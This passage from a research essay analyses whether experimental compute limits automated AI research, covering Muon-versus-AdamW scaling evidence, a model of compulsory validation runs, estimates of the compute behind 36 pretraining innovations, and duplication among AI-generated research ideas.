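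Wen and colleagues may have made a similar mistake. For their largest models, they adjusted AdamW's weight decay but left Muon's unchanged, because a single value had worked nearly as well as the best one in models of up to about half a billion parameters. Such small errors matter because loss falls so slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute.

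Batch size also affects how Muon compares with AdamW. Large training runs process many tokens per step to make full use of thousands of chips, and AdamW performs poorly with very large batches. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on trillions of tokens. Muon and SOAP, another optimizer that works on whole matrices, consistently beat AdamW. Both remained efficient with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. Qiu's batches had only about 0.12 million tokens. Wen's prediction for 7 billion parameters has therefore not held up in practice, although Wen assumed far less training text per parameter than NVIDIA used.

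Other results from 2026 depend on how researchers measure the gain. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) puts Muon's compute saving at 1.55 times. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison on equal data, but AdamW was ahead on small language models when measured by time, because the Muon step took more than half of training time. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon learned more per step at every size tested, from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, but AdamW reached intermediate losses sooner. For large language models, Liu and colleagues put Muon's extra time at only 1–3%.

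In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared how models trained with Muon and AdamW performed after fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to particular tasks. The AdamW models performed better when the first stage of training used enough text, and larger models needed less text per parameter to reach that point. A lab that compared only the loss before fine-tuning could therefore choose the wrong optimizer.

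In 2025, three competent teams using models of similar size estimated Muon's advantage at about 1.9, 1.4 and 1.1 for their largest models. Qiu's scaling rules then explained much of the disagreement without larger runs. But a lab deciding whether to use Muon in an expensive training run would have had good reason to test it on a bigger model first.

### A model of compulsory validation

A validation run is a large experiment that checks whether a result from small proxy experiments holds near full scale. Suppose a lab can do 100 validation runs a year, testing one idea in each, and 20 succeed. If more labor improved the screening of ideas so much that every run succeeded, the lab would get 100 successes, five times as many. Adding still more labor could not raise the number further, because each success needs its own run.

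The lab now uses five runs per success, of which one is compulsory and four are failures. Better screening can only replace the failures. Let g be the number of failed runs per success, and l the labor per success, with today's amount set to 1. Suppose that labor and failed runs are good substitutes, with a constant elasticity of 2 between them, and that today's labor is worth as much as the failed runs. Then

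$$\sqrt{g} = 4 - 2\sqrt{l}$$

σ for the whole process concerns the trade-off between labor and all runs, including the compulsory ones. Applying the definition of σ to 1 + g runs per success gives

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{g}\,\left(1 + 4\sqrt{g}\right)}{2(1+g)}$$

| Total labor (today = 1) | Successes per year | Failed runs per success | σ for the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 1.8 |
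| 5.6 | 50 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

At first, most of the compute goes into failed runs, which labor can replace. As screening improves, the compulsory runs take up a growing share of the compute, and σ falls even though labor replaces failed runs as readily as before. σ drops below 1 when labor has grown about eightfold and 62 of the 100 runs succeed. The starting value depends on the assumptions, but σ also falls under less favorable ones. If doubling the labor per success only halves the number of failures, σ starts at 0.9 and approaches 0.5.

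The ceiling is less rigid than in the model, because labor can reduce the compute each run needs as well as screen ideas. If labor cuts that compute by a factor of ten, the lab can do 1,000 runs, and the ceiling rises from 5 to 50 times today's output. σ then follows the same path as in the table, but each row takes ten times as much labor. If labor can keep reducing the compute per run, there may be no fixed ceiling.

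A lab can also test several ideas in one run. At today's success rate of 20%, ten ideas would all work together about once in ten million runs. If screening raised the rate to 95% and the ideas didn't interfere, about 60% of ten-idea runs would succeed. 100 runs would then confirm about 600 ideas, 30 times as many as the same number of runs confirms today at the same cost.

The model also assumes that a failed run has no value. Moonshot's 53-billion-parameter trial failed in this sense, but it showed what was wrong with Muon and led to QK-Clip. Counting such lessons would raise output at every level of labor, but it would also make compute more valuable, because the lessons come from running experiments.

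### Small experiments in place of large ones

Whether labor can greatly reduce the compute needed for validation depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues showed that researchers could tune hyperparameters on a small model and transfer them to one orders of magnitude larger. Their method, μP, sets the learning rate and initial weights so that each training step changes every layer's output by a similar amount, however wide the layer is. A lab can then try many settings on the small model and train the large one only once.

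Later work shows that such transfer is useful but imperfect. The theory behind μP assumes infinitely wide layers. In real models, Qiu and colleagues found that the best learning rate for some matrix-based optimizers still drifted as width increased. Most of this drift went away when they set the overall size of each update exactly, but they still advise caution when a model's width changes by more than a factor of ten.

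*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) illustrates the strengths and limits of small experiments. Xin tested a variant of Muon that weakens weight decay late in training, using a single T4, a modest older chip, and models with 1.9 to 15 million active parameters. About 90% of the variant's apparent advantage disappeared once the ordinary version was equally well tuned. But the small remaining advantage grew with model size, from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte (a measure of prediction error). Settings extrapolated from the two smallest models were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high for the third and increased its prediction error by up to 0.002 bits per byte, about 40% of the difference Xin was trying to measure. Xin tested only three model sizes and repeated the runs with different seeds only for the smallest.

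Researchers can also reproduce the instabilities of large models in small ones. In 2023, almost two years before the K2 report, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues trained small Transformers at unusually high learning rates and found the same runaway attention scores that had disrupted larger models. Normalizing queries and keys helped at both scales. A team that had run the same test on Muon, without normalization, might have found K2's problem using little compute.

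A small run would probably not have revealed the problem. Moonshot trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one with QK-Clip and one without, and their losses were almost the same. Moonshot ran this test to show that clipping does no harm, but the result also suggests that plain Muon works well at that size. High scores can also occur without causing problems. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a finished 7-billion-parameter model with a score of about 4,800, which barely changed during fine-tuning with Muon.

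More recent work tries to predict such problems before anyone trains the large model. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) measures models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters and finds that, in some late layers, the strengths of the gradient's directions fall almost in proportion to model size. The usual five Newton–Schulz rounds will therefore be too inaccurate for these layers in frontier models, but labs can prevent this by using more rounds or better coefficients. DeepSeek-V4, a very large model, was already trained with ten rounds. Researchers can predict some other effects of scale without running any experiment. *Dion* (2025) estimates Muon's extra cost for a model the size of Llama 3 405B from the published details of how Meta trained it, and concludes that existing versions of Muon would repeat much of the work across chips.

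### Which problems really needed scale

The table lists the main problems with Muon and SOAP and the cheapest way in which a lab might have found each one.

| Problem | Where it became apparent | Cheapest likely way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights keep growing | Larger models trained on more text | Long training of an 800-million-parameter model |
| Update size depends on matrix shape | Larger models | Algebra |
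| Attention scores explode | Trial with 53 billion parameters | Stress test on a small model without normalization |
| Newton–Schulz becomes inaccurate | Predicted for frontier models | Measurements on models of different sizes |
| Extra cost on large clusters | Predicted for a 405-billion-parameter model | Arithmetic |
| AdamW wins after fine-tuning | Models trained on a lot of text | Fine-tuning the test models too |
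| SOAP becomes unstable | Very large batches | Unclear |

Labs don't seem to have needed a near-frontier run for most of these problems. The 800-million-parameter test of weight decay used only about 1/6,000 of K2's training compute. The instability in SOAP is the best candidate for an effect that requires a lot of compute, because it appears only with large batches, and thousands of steps with 100 million tokens each use a lot of it even for a small model. But Khona and colleagues attribute the instability to SOAP's reliance on outdated information about the gradient, a cause that a theorist might have suspected beforehand.

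This judgment benefits from hindsight. Once a large run has revealed a problem, researchers know what to look for and can design a small experiment that reproduces it. Before the K2 trial, exploding attention scores were one of many things that could have gone wrong, and testing small models for all of them would have taken a lot of labor and some compute. The list is also biased, since papers are more likely to include problems that researchers have reproduced or explained than problems a lab noticed in a large run and never understood.

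AI researchers could make that kind of advance testing much easier. With a thousand times today's labor, a lab could work through long lists of possible failures, calculate which ones should get worse with scale, and stress-test small models for the rest. It could also build more safeguards like QK-Clip, which limits the scores without anyone having to predict when or in which heads they will explode. Both would reduce the compute needed for validation, so the ceiling in the model would rise along with labor. But a large run also tests for problems that nobody has thought of, and we can't tell from Muon's history how many of those remain once a lab has checked everything it can think of. If there are usually a few, the lab still needs some large runs, and σ falls as those runs come to take up most of its compute.

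## The compute behind 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Muon is only one innovation, and scaling it up may have been unusually difficult. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting access to chips. The estimates are also relevant to how well researchers could manage if compute stopped growing.

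All 36 innovations were used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models they built on. Barnett chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were among the best open models when they came out, and because their developers had described the training in detail. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper, including the ablations. The table shows some of the innovations that took the least compute and some that took the most, with the time the same work would take on eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed.

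| Innovation | Year | FLOPs | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 47 minutes |
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 hours |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 1 year |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.5 years |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 3.8 years |

Byte-pair encoding splits rare words into common fragments. Multi-head latent attention compresses the data that attention keeps in memory, and multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several future tokens at once.

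Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation. Eight of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers can check them in a few training steps. Some still need many chips at once. Tests of PTD-P, a method for splitting a model across chips, for example, used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

### Rising costs under a low cap

Among the other 27 innovations, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold per year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The computation chips delivered per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold per year, so spending on compute for each innovation nearly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOPs.

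Yet Barnett also finds that a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This conclusion is less reassuring when the innovations are sorted by date.

| Date of innovation | Number | Number under the GPT-2 cap |
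|---|---|---|
| Up to 2021 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 8 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

One of the eight innovations from 2024 exceeds the cap only slightly, but most exceed it by a factor of 30 or more. The result for eight H100s can't show such a trend because it covers only the 23 innovations whose hardware is known, none of which date from 2024.

The sample probably exaggerates the trend. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 came from Meta or DeepSeek, which had reason to test them near the scale at which they planned to use them. Older innovations made the list after others had tested them for years, but Barnett counts only the compute used for the original paper. Some recent work that needed little compute is also missing. DeepSeek-V3 introduced DualPipe, a new way of scheduling work across chips, but the list includes only the earlier method that DualPipe builds on.

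The rise in compute per innovation could imply a high or low σ, depending on its cause. If researchers used more compute only because it got cheaper, they must have been substituting it for labor very easily. With constant wages and constant labor per innovation, the figures would imply a σ of about 3.5. But if larger models required larger experiments, researchers had little choice but to use more compute, and the same figures are compatible with a σ near zero. Labs also had more money each year and may have run bigger tests simply because they could afford them. Barnett has no data on labor, so the list isn't enough to distinguish these explanations or show a change in σ.

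The cap result looks like stronger evidence that labs can do without compute. The 21 innovations that fit under the cap account for 0.5% of the compute used for all 36. If all innovations were equally valuable, researchers could have given up 99.5% of their compute and kept 58% of the results. Under a CES production function with σ = 0.71 and equal weights, the same cut would leave 2% of output.

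However, the comparison relies on hindsight, because researchers with 0.5% of the compute would not have known which 21 ideas to use it on. Innovations also differ enormously in value. The Transformer accounts for most of the progress in Gundlach's estimate, yet the experiments behind it used about 1/2,600 of the compute that Barnett attributes to the Chinchilla paper. And we can't use the share of past ideas that needed little compute to predict how many such ideas remain for a lab with a thousand times more labor.

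A cap might also do less damage than this calculation implies. Barnett expects that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, stop them earlier and look for ideas that need little compute. Papers can also use far more compute than they need. For example, Porian and colleagues' later replication of the Chinchilla result would have fit under the GPT-2 cap.

### What the papers leave out

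For most innovations on the list, the published experiments used far less compute than the training runs that adopted the innovation. The median total among the 27 is 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 1/1,200 of DeepSeek-V3's final run and 1/14,000 of the run for the largest Llama 3 model. Each total covers many experiments, so training any single model took even less. DeepSeek's own tests of multi-head latent attention and multi-token prediction were much larger, each using about 5% as much compute as V3's final run.

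Confirming a discovery may take a lot of compute even if making it took little. Barnett warns that large-scale validation often appears in later papers, if at all. For two innovations, the list includes both the original work and DeepSeek's later test. Fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, took 6.6 × 10²² FLOPs to develop and 8.6 × 10²² for DeepSeek to validate. For multi-token prediction, DeepSeek's test used a little less than half as much compute as the original paper. Both ideas took a lot of compute to develop, so these cases don't show how much is needed to confirm an idea that took as little as the Transformer. If every innovation needs a large-scale test, the compute required for validation could limit research even when discovery needs little.

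The papers also omit most failures. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A lab also has to use compute to test each of these at large scale.

Barnett's figures might leave out much of the compute used for research. They add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for all 36 innovations, only 4% of the compute for the largest Llama 3 model. Labs use far more than that on research. At OpenAI, final training runs took only about a tenth of the research and development compute budget in 2024.

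Josh You of Epoch AI published the estimate for OpenAI in 2025. According to press reports, the company spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and another $1 billion on research compute, with the $1 billion spread over "multiple years". Josh You took this to mean two years and doubled the $1 billion, which gives the total of $5 billion, then estimated the cost of each released model to find the share of final runs. GPT-4.5, for example, was probably trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

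The remaining nine-tenths didn't all go to testing ideas. Chips also tend to sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs make up a larger share of the operations performed than of the money spent. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax's 23% on final runs fits this, but Z.ai's 12% doesn't. MiniMax's figure also includes a video model, Hailuo, whose training cost is very uncertain, and excluding that cost lowers the share to about 12%. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for OLMo 3, an openly developed family of models.

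Labs find experiments worth paying for, but we can't infer σ from compute's large share of spending at one date. Compute could take most of the budget because it is hard to replace, or because it is cheap for what it adds. To tell which, we'd need to know how the share changes when compute becomes cheaper relative to labor.

### Did scarcer large experiments slow progress?

If small experiments are a poor guide to large models, the number of large experiments should limit progress. In the Forethought note, Davidson replies that near-frontier experiments became much rarer over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow.

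Such experiments do seem to have become rarer worldwide. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, while world AI computing capacity, based on its count of chips, has grown only about 3.3-fold per year since 2022. At these rates, the number of frontier-sized runs that the world's AI chips could support falls by about a third every year.

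But total compute was growing quickly all this time, and that growth could have hidden a bottleneck. Suppose the amount of useful experimentation is

$$E = \frac{K}{T^{s}}$$

K is the compute available for experiments, T is the compute of the largest training run, and s measures how much it matters how large an experiment is relative to that run. If s is 0, compute is equally useful however large the frontier models are, while if s is 1, only the size relative to the frontier matters. The table shows how E would change each year if T grew fivefold per year and experiments kept a constant share of all compute. For OpenAI, it uses growth of about fourfold per year in 2024 and 2025, from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

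| s | Yearly change in E, whole world | Yearly change in E, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 3.3 | × 4.0 |
| 0.5 | × 1.5 | × 1.8 |
| 1 | × 0.66 | × 0.8 |

Davidson's argument works well against the extreme view that s is 1. But if s is below about 0.75, useful experimentation kept growing even though near-frontier experiments became scarcer, and we have no reason to expect a slowdown. In that case, steady progress doesn't rule out a serious bottleneck that would appear only once K stopped growing.

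The number of near-frontier experiments OpenAI could run may not have fallen in recent years. Its compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which also states that a million H100s could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025, although roughly half of its compute that year went to serving users. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. If T barely grew while K quadrupled, OpenAI could run more large experiments, whatever the value of s.

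Near-frontier experiments could also have become scarcer while remaining plentiful relative to labor. Suppose σ is 0.71 and a lab starts with a hundred times as many of these experiments, relative to its labor, as in the balanced case where both inputs equal 1. Losing nine-tenths of them would reduce its output by just over a third, compared with three-quarters for a lab that starts from the balanced case. A decade of decline in the number of experiments might therefore have reduced output only modestly, and growth in the number of researchers could have made up for it.

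A slowdown in progress would also be hard to rule out. Ho's best guess is that better software cuts the training compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The published estimates Ho reviews have error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. With this much uncertainty, a halving of the pace could easily go unnoticed. Part of the measured progress also comes from algorithms whose gains grow with scale, so larger training runs could have kept the total rising while researchers discovered less.

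Ho suspects that progress has sped up in recent years, which would favor Davidson's view. Ho also thinks much of the gain came from better training data rather than better algorithms, and Barnett's list includes only a few such innovations. Even so, Ho expects compute bottlenecks to be strong. He puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%, toward the low end of Davidson's 10 to 40%.

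A better test would be a lab whose compute stayed flat while its labor grew. MiniMax and Z.ai come closest to showing what a lab can do with little compute, since each spent less than a twentieth of OpenAI's research budget on compute. But they could learn from richer labs' experiments, and their own compute wasn't fixed.

The growth in compute that might have hidden a bottleneck can't continue at the same pace for long. OpenAI's compute has grown faster than the world's, which raised its share to 10–15% at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80% within five years, and after that, their compute could hardly grow faster than chip production.

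The ratio of compute to labor may also soon start to fall. Staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold per year between 2023 and 2025, according to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, so OpenAI's fourfold growth in compute meant more compute per person. Davidson's evidence comes from this period of rising compute per researcher, whereas automation would increase the labor per unit of compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. A lab whose chips followed this trend could raise its ratio of AI labor to experimental compute about 1.8-fold in a year without changing how it divides its chips between them.

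## Duplication among research ideas written by AI

If AI labor keeps growing faster than experimental compute, labs will be able to think of far more ideas than they can test. As in the example of the 10,000 training recipes, having more ideas to choose from lets a lab with good judgment replace more tests with thought, but only if the ideas differ from one another. Copies of one AI model might keep proposing the same few hundred ideas.

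### 4,000 ideas, about 200 of them distinct

The best-known evidence of such repetition is in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* by Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They recruited 104 language-processing researchers, of whom 49 wrote one research idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, with some doing both. Each idea had to be a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as coding or factual accuracy. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched each human idea with one of its own on the same topic. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in the same style, after which experts could no longer tell the human ideas from the AI ones.

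Reviewers rated the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, and the human ideas 4.84. The human ideas probably weren't the writers' best, since most of the writers came up with an idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

The agent chose its entries from a pool of 4,000 short ideas it had written per topic. Each time it wrote, it first saw ten related papers and the titles of its earlier ideas, which it was supposed not to repeat. To find repeats, Si and colleagues compared the ideas' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. After they dropped every idea with a similarity above 0.8 to an earlier one, only about 200 of the 4,000 remained. New ideas also became rarer as the agent went on, so a longer run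 would have added few.

The figure of 200 is very sensitive to mistakes by the filter, because each new idea had to differ from all the earlier ones. If all 4,000 ideas had been different but the filter had wrongly matched 0.5% of pairs at random, it would still have left only about 200. Si and colleagues chose the threshold after reading sample pairs, which makes a large error rate unlikely, but they could easily have missed one of 0.5%. The filter could also have made the opposite mistake and kept the same idea twice in different words. The agent's model dates from June 2024, so the exact number is weak evidence about current models.

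### What a larger choice of ideas is worth

How much repetition matters depends on how well a lab can judge ideas before testing them. If the lab can predict half the variation in quality, the idea it rates highest out of 4,000 different ones is on average as good as the best of about 115 ideas picked at random and tested. If duplicates leave only 200 different ideas, that figure falls to about 24, so duplication removes four-fifths of the saving in tests. But if the lab can predict just 4% of the variation, the figure is between two and three for 4,000 different ideas and about two for 200. A lab with poor judgment loses almost nothing to duplicates, because it would have been unlikely to pick out the best idea anyway.

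Judgment of the ideas was poor in the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, spending about 100 hours on each. Reviewers who didn't know where an idea came from then scored the finished projects. The table compares those scores with the ones the ideas received before they were carried out.

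| Score out of 10 | Human, on paper | Human, carried out | AI, on paper | AI, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures once people had carried the ideas out. The human ideas then scored slightly higher, but that could be due to chance, since there were only 43 projects. More importantly for choosing ideas, scores on paper were mostly a weak guide to scores afterward. The AI ideas that were rated more exciting on paper even tended to be among the less exciting AI ideas after someone had carried them out.

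AI judges didn't help at the time. In the first study, the best of them told the top quarter of ideas from the bottom quarter with 53.3% accuracy. Guessing gives 50%, and human reviewers agreed with each other 56.1% of the time. TasteVal suggests that AI judgment about experiments has improved a great deal since then. If AI judgment about ideas improves too, duplication will do more harm, because a lab that can recognize a very good idea gains more from having many different ideas to choose from.

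### Similar answers from different models

A lab could use several models to avoid repetition, but different models may produce similar ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from more than 70 language models. For the 25 models it reports in detail, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family gave word-for-word the same motto for a social media page.

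The average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 between models is not far above what one would expect from answers that express different ideas. Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked instead at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that these typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 because they shared a topic and a format. Some excess similarity remains, since Jiang's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as Schaeffer's.

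Schaeffer's team also had 15 newer models write metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People might well do the same. The team began collecting human answers for comparison but didn't use them because it suspected that AI had written most of them.

Models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give one-third. Part of this is presumably because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which would affect people too. More worryingly for a lab, more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. A lab will want to use the best models, and those may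 add the least variety to each other.

Metaphors and exam questions are very different from research, but *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) measures the similarity of research ideas themselves. The study used five agent frameworks, each with five different language models, to write 219,655 ideas in 155 areas of science. Each idea started from five recent papers. Within an area, the average distance between two AI ideas (1 minus their similarity) was 0.554, versus 0.599 for two of the human papers. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart, so mixing models closed about a third of the gap. GPT-5.4 had the narrowest range of the five models, in line with Kim's finding about accuracy.

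A gap of 7.5% can be consistent with Si's result that 95% of ideas were repeats, because average distance is a poor measure of repetition. If 1,000 ideas consisted of 100 different ones, each written ten times, fewer than 1% of pairs would be duplicates and the average would hardly change. Tang and Yang also gave their agents different papers to start from each time, and the agents' ideas stayed close to those papers. Their average distance from the starting papers was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited the same starting papers. Agents that stay this close to their reading will produce varied ideas if the reading varies.

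### How many independent researchers are a thousand copies?

Statisticians have a standard formula for how much information correlated estimates contain:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

If N estimates have a correlation of r with each other, their average is as precise as the average of N_eff independent estimates. N_eff falls from N when r = 0 to 1 when r = 1. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/r, so even a low correlation limits N_eff. The table applies the formula to copies of an AI researcher.

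| Copies | r = 0.005 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 67 | 17 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 167 | 20 | 2.5 |
| no limit | 200 | 20 | 2.5 |

At r = 0.05, going from 10 copies to 100 adds about ten independent researchers, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only three.

The right value of r for AI researchers is very uncertain. The low value fits Si's agent if its 200 distinct ideas were equally common, because two draws would then match one time in 200. The high value fits Kim's models if they shared an error 40% of the time and otherwise guessed, which would give the observed 60% agreement. The middle column is only an illustration. The ceiling differs by a factor of 80 between the low and high values.

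A more basic problem with applying the formula to research is that it concerns averages, whereas a lab looking for a better optimizer cares about the best idea. Suppose each copy picks at random from the same 20 ideas. The correlation is 0.05, and a thousand copies really do produce only 20 ideas. Now suppose the copies have a thousand different ideas, but a shared blind spot makes all of them somewhat better or worse together, so that their quality also has a correlation of 0.05. The best of these ideas is on average as good as the best of about 750 independent ones. The same correlation is therefore compatible with a severe shortage of ideas and with almost no shortage. To find out which applies, a lab has to count how often its agents repeat each other, because it can't infer this from their average similarity.

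### Fewer effective researchers or a lower σ

Even where the formula does apply, it describes less effective labor, which, as in the earlier headcount example, can be mistaken for a low σ if someone counts copies. The size of the mistake depends on ε, the percentage gain in effective labor from 1% more copies. Under the formula, this is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1-r}{1+(N-1)r}$$

With compute fixed, 1% more copies lowers the marginal product of effective labor, relative to compute's, by ε/σ percent. It also lowers what each further copy adds to effective labor, by 2(1 − ε) percent. Someone who counts copies would therefore measure an elasticity σ′ given by

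$$\frac{1}{\sigma'} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma} + 2(1-\varepsilon)$$

Suppose r = 0.05 and the true σ between effective labor and compute is 2, which makes them good substitutes. The measured elasticity is then 1.7 with one copy, 0.98 with ten, 0.57 with a hundred and 0.51 with a thousand. Labor and compute would appear to change from substitutes to complements, even though the true σ stays at 2.

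The distinction matters for a forecast because the remedies differ, even though output levels off in either case. With equal weights on labor and compute, 20 effective researchers bring the pace of progress to 7.5 times today's, while a thousand independent ones would bring it to 266 times. The lab in this example needs researchers who think differently from one another, which might take only a change of prompt, while a lab with a real compute bottleneck needs more chips.

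Duplication could lead to a real fall in σ if new ideas come mainly from experiments. Suppose a lab with twice the compute sees twice as many surprising results, and these put twice as many different ideas within its agents' reach. Effective labor L is then roughly

$$\frac{1}{L} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{r}{K}$$

This is a CES function with an elasticity of 0.5, the same form as the earlier formula for training with a lagging component. With r = 0.05 and an elasticity of 2 between effective labor and compute as before, the overall σ is close to 2 when copies are scarce. It drops to 0.68 at ten copies per unit of compute and 0.51 at a hundred. A better measure of labor would not remove this fall, because the copies now run out of ideas for lack of experiments.

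Some evidence suggests that ideas depend on experiments in this way. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that automatically carries out AI-written ideas for improving code adapted from the NanoGPT speedrun. GPT-5 found better ideas when it could see the results of earlier ones than when it wrote the same number of ideas, up to 240, without seeing results. But this comparison measures the quality of the best idea, and the number of different ideas may not have grown. Even with results, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon leveled off, while Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving over ten rounds.

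A lab can filter out duplicates before spending experimental compute on them, since comparing two texts takes almost no compute next to a training run. In the same study, Si and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to propose ideas, without such a filter, and rewarded it according to how well each idea worked. At the start, 51 of 128 ideas were variants of two simple ones: changing the type of normalization and averaging the model's weights over the course of training. After 68 rounds, 119 of 128 were. Each idea could use eight chips for up to 25 minutes, so testing those 119 variants could take nearly 400 chip-hours. A filter would have saved most of that time, but it would have left at most 11 ideas to test.

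### Making AI researchers differ

The easiest way to reduce duplication is to give each copy a different starting point. In the Anthropic project on supervising a strong model with a weaker one, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel and shared their findings in a forum. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compares a team that chose its own directions with one whose members were each assigned a different direction. Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families of methods. The team that chose its own directions soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The team with assigned directions kept exploring widely, progressed much faster and ended with a better result.

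The instructions were short and deliberately vague. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, one copy was told to start with interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, and another with giving some training examples more weight. The comparison covers one problem and one team of nine in each condition, so it can't show whether a thousand copies would keep pursuing different ideas. Someone would also have to think of a thousand starting points. But adding variety without adding agents made the research go faster, which suggests that the first team was short of effective labor.

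Duplication also depends on how copies communicate. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that product ideas from GPT-4o were much less varied when each came from a separate session, presumably because every session began with the same obvious idea. Having the model draft a list and then revise it for variety helped, though people working without AI still produced the most varied ideas. Copies therefore benefit from knowing what the others have proposed, although Si's agent in 2024 had a list of its earlier titles but still repeated itself.

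Discussion among agents seems to be less useful than a list. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents discuss a topic and write a joint research proposal, many times per topic. Increasing the group from three agents to seven raised the effective number of different proposals only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Chen and colleagues divide these figures by the number of agents and report a steep drop in diversity, from 1.03 to 0.47 per agent. This overstates the problem, because each discussion produced one proposal regardless of the group's size. Roles made a larger difference. Groups of agents playing junior researchers reached an effective number of 8.1, compared with 4.7 for groups playing experts from different fields, though the experts' proposals were of somewhat higher quality.

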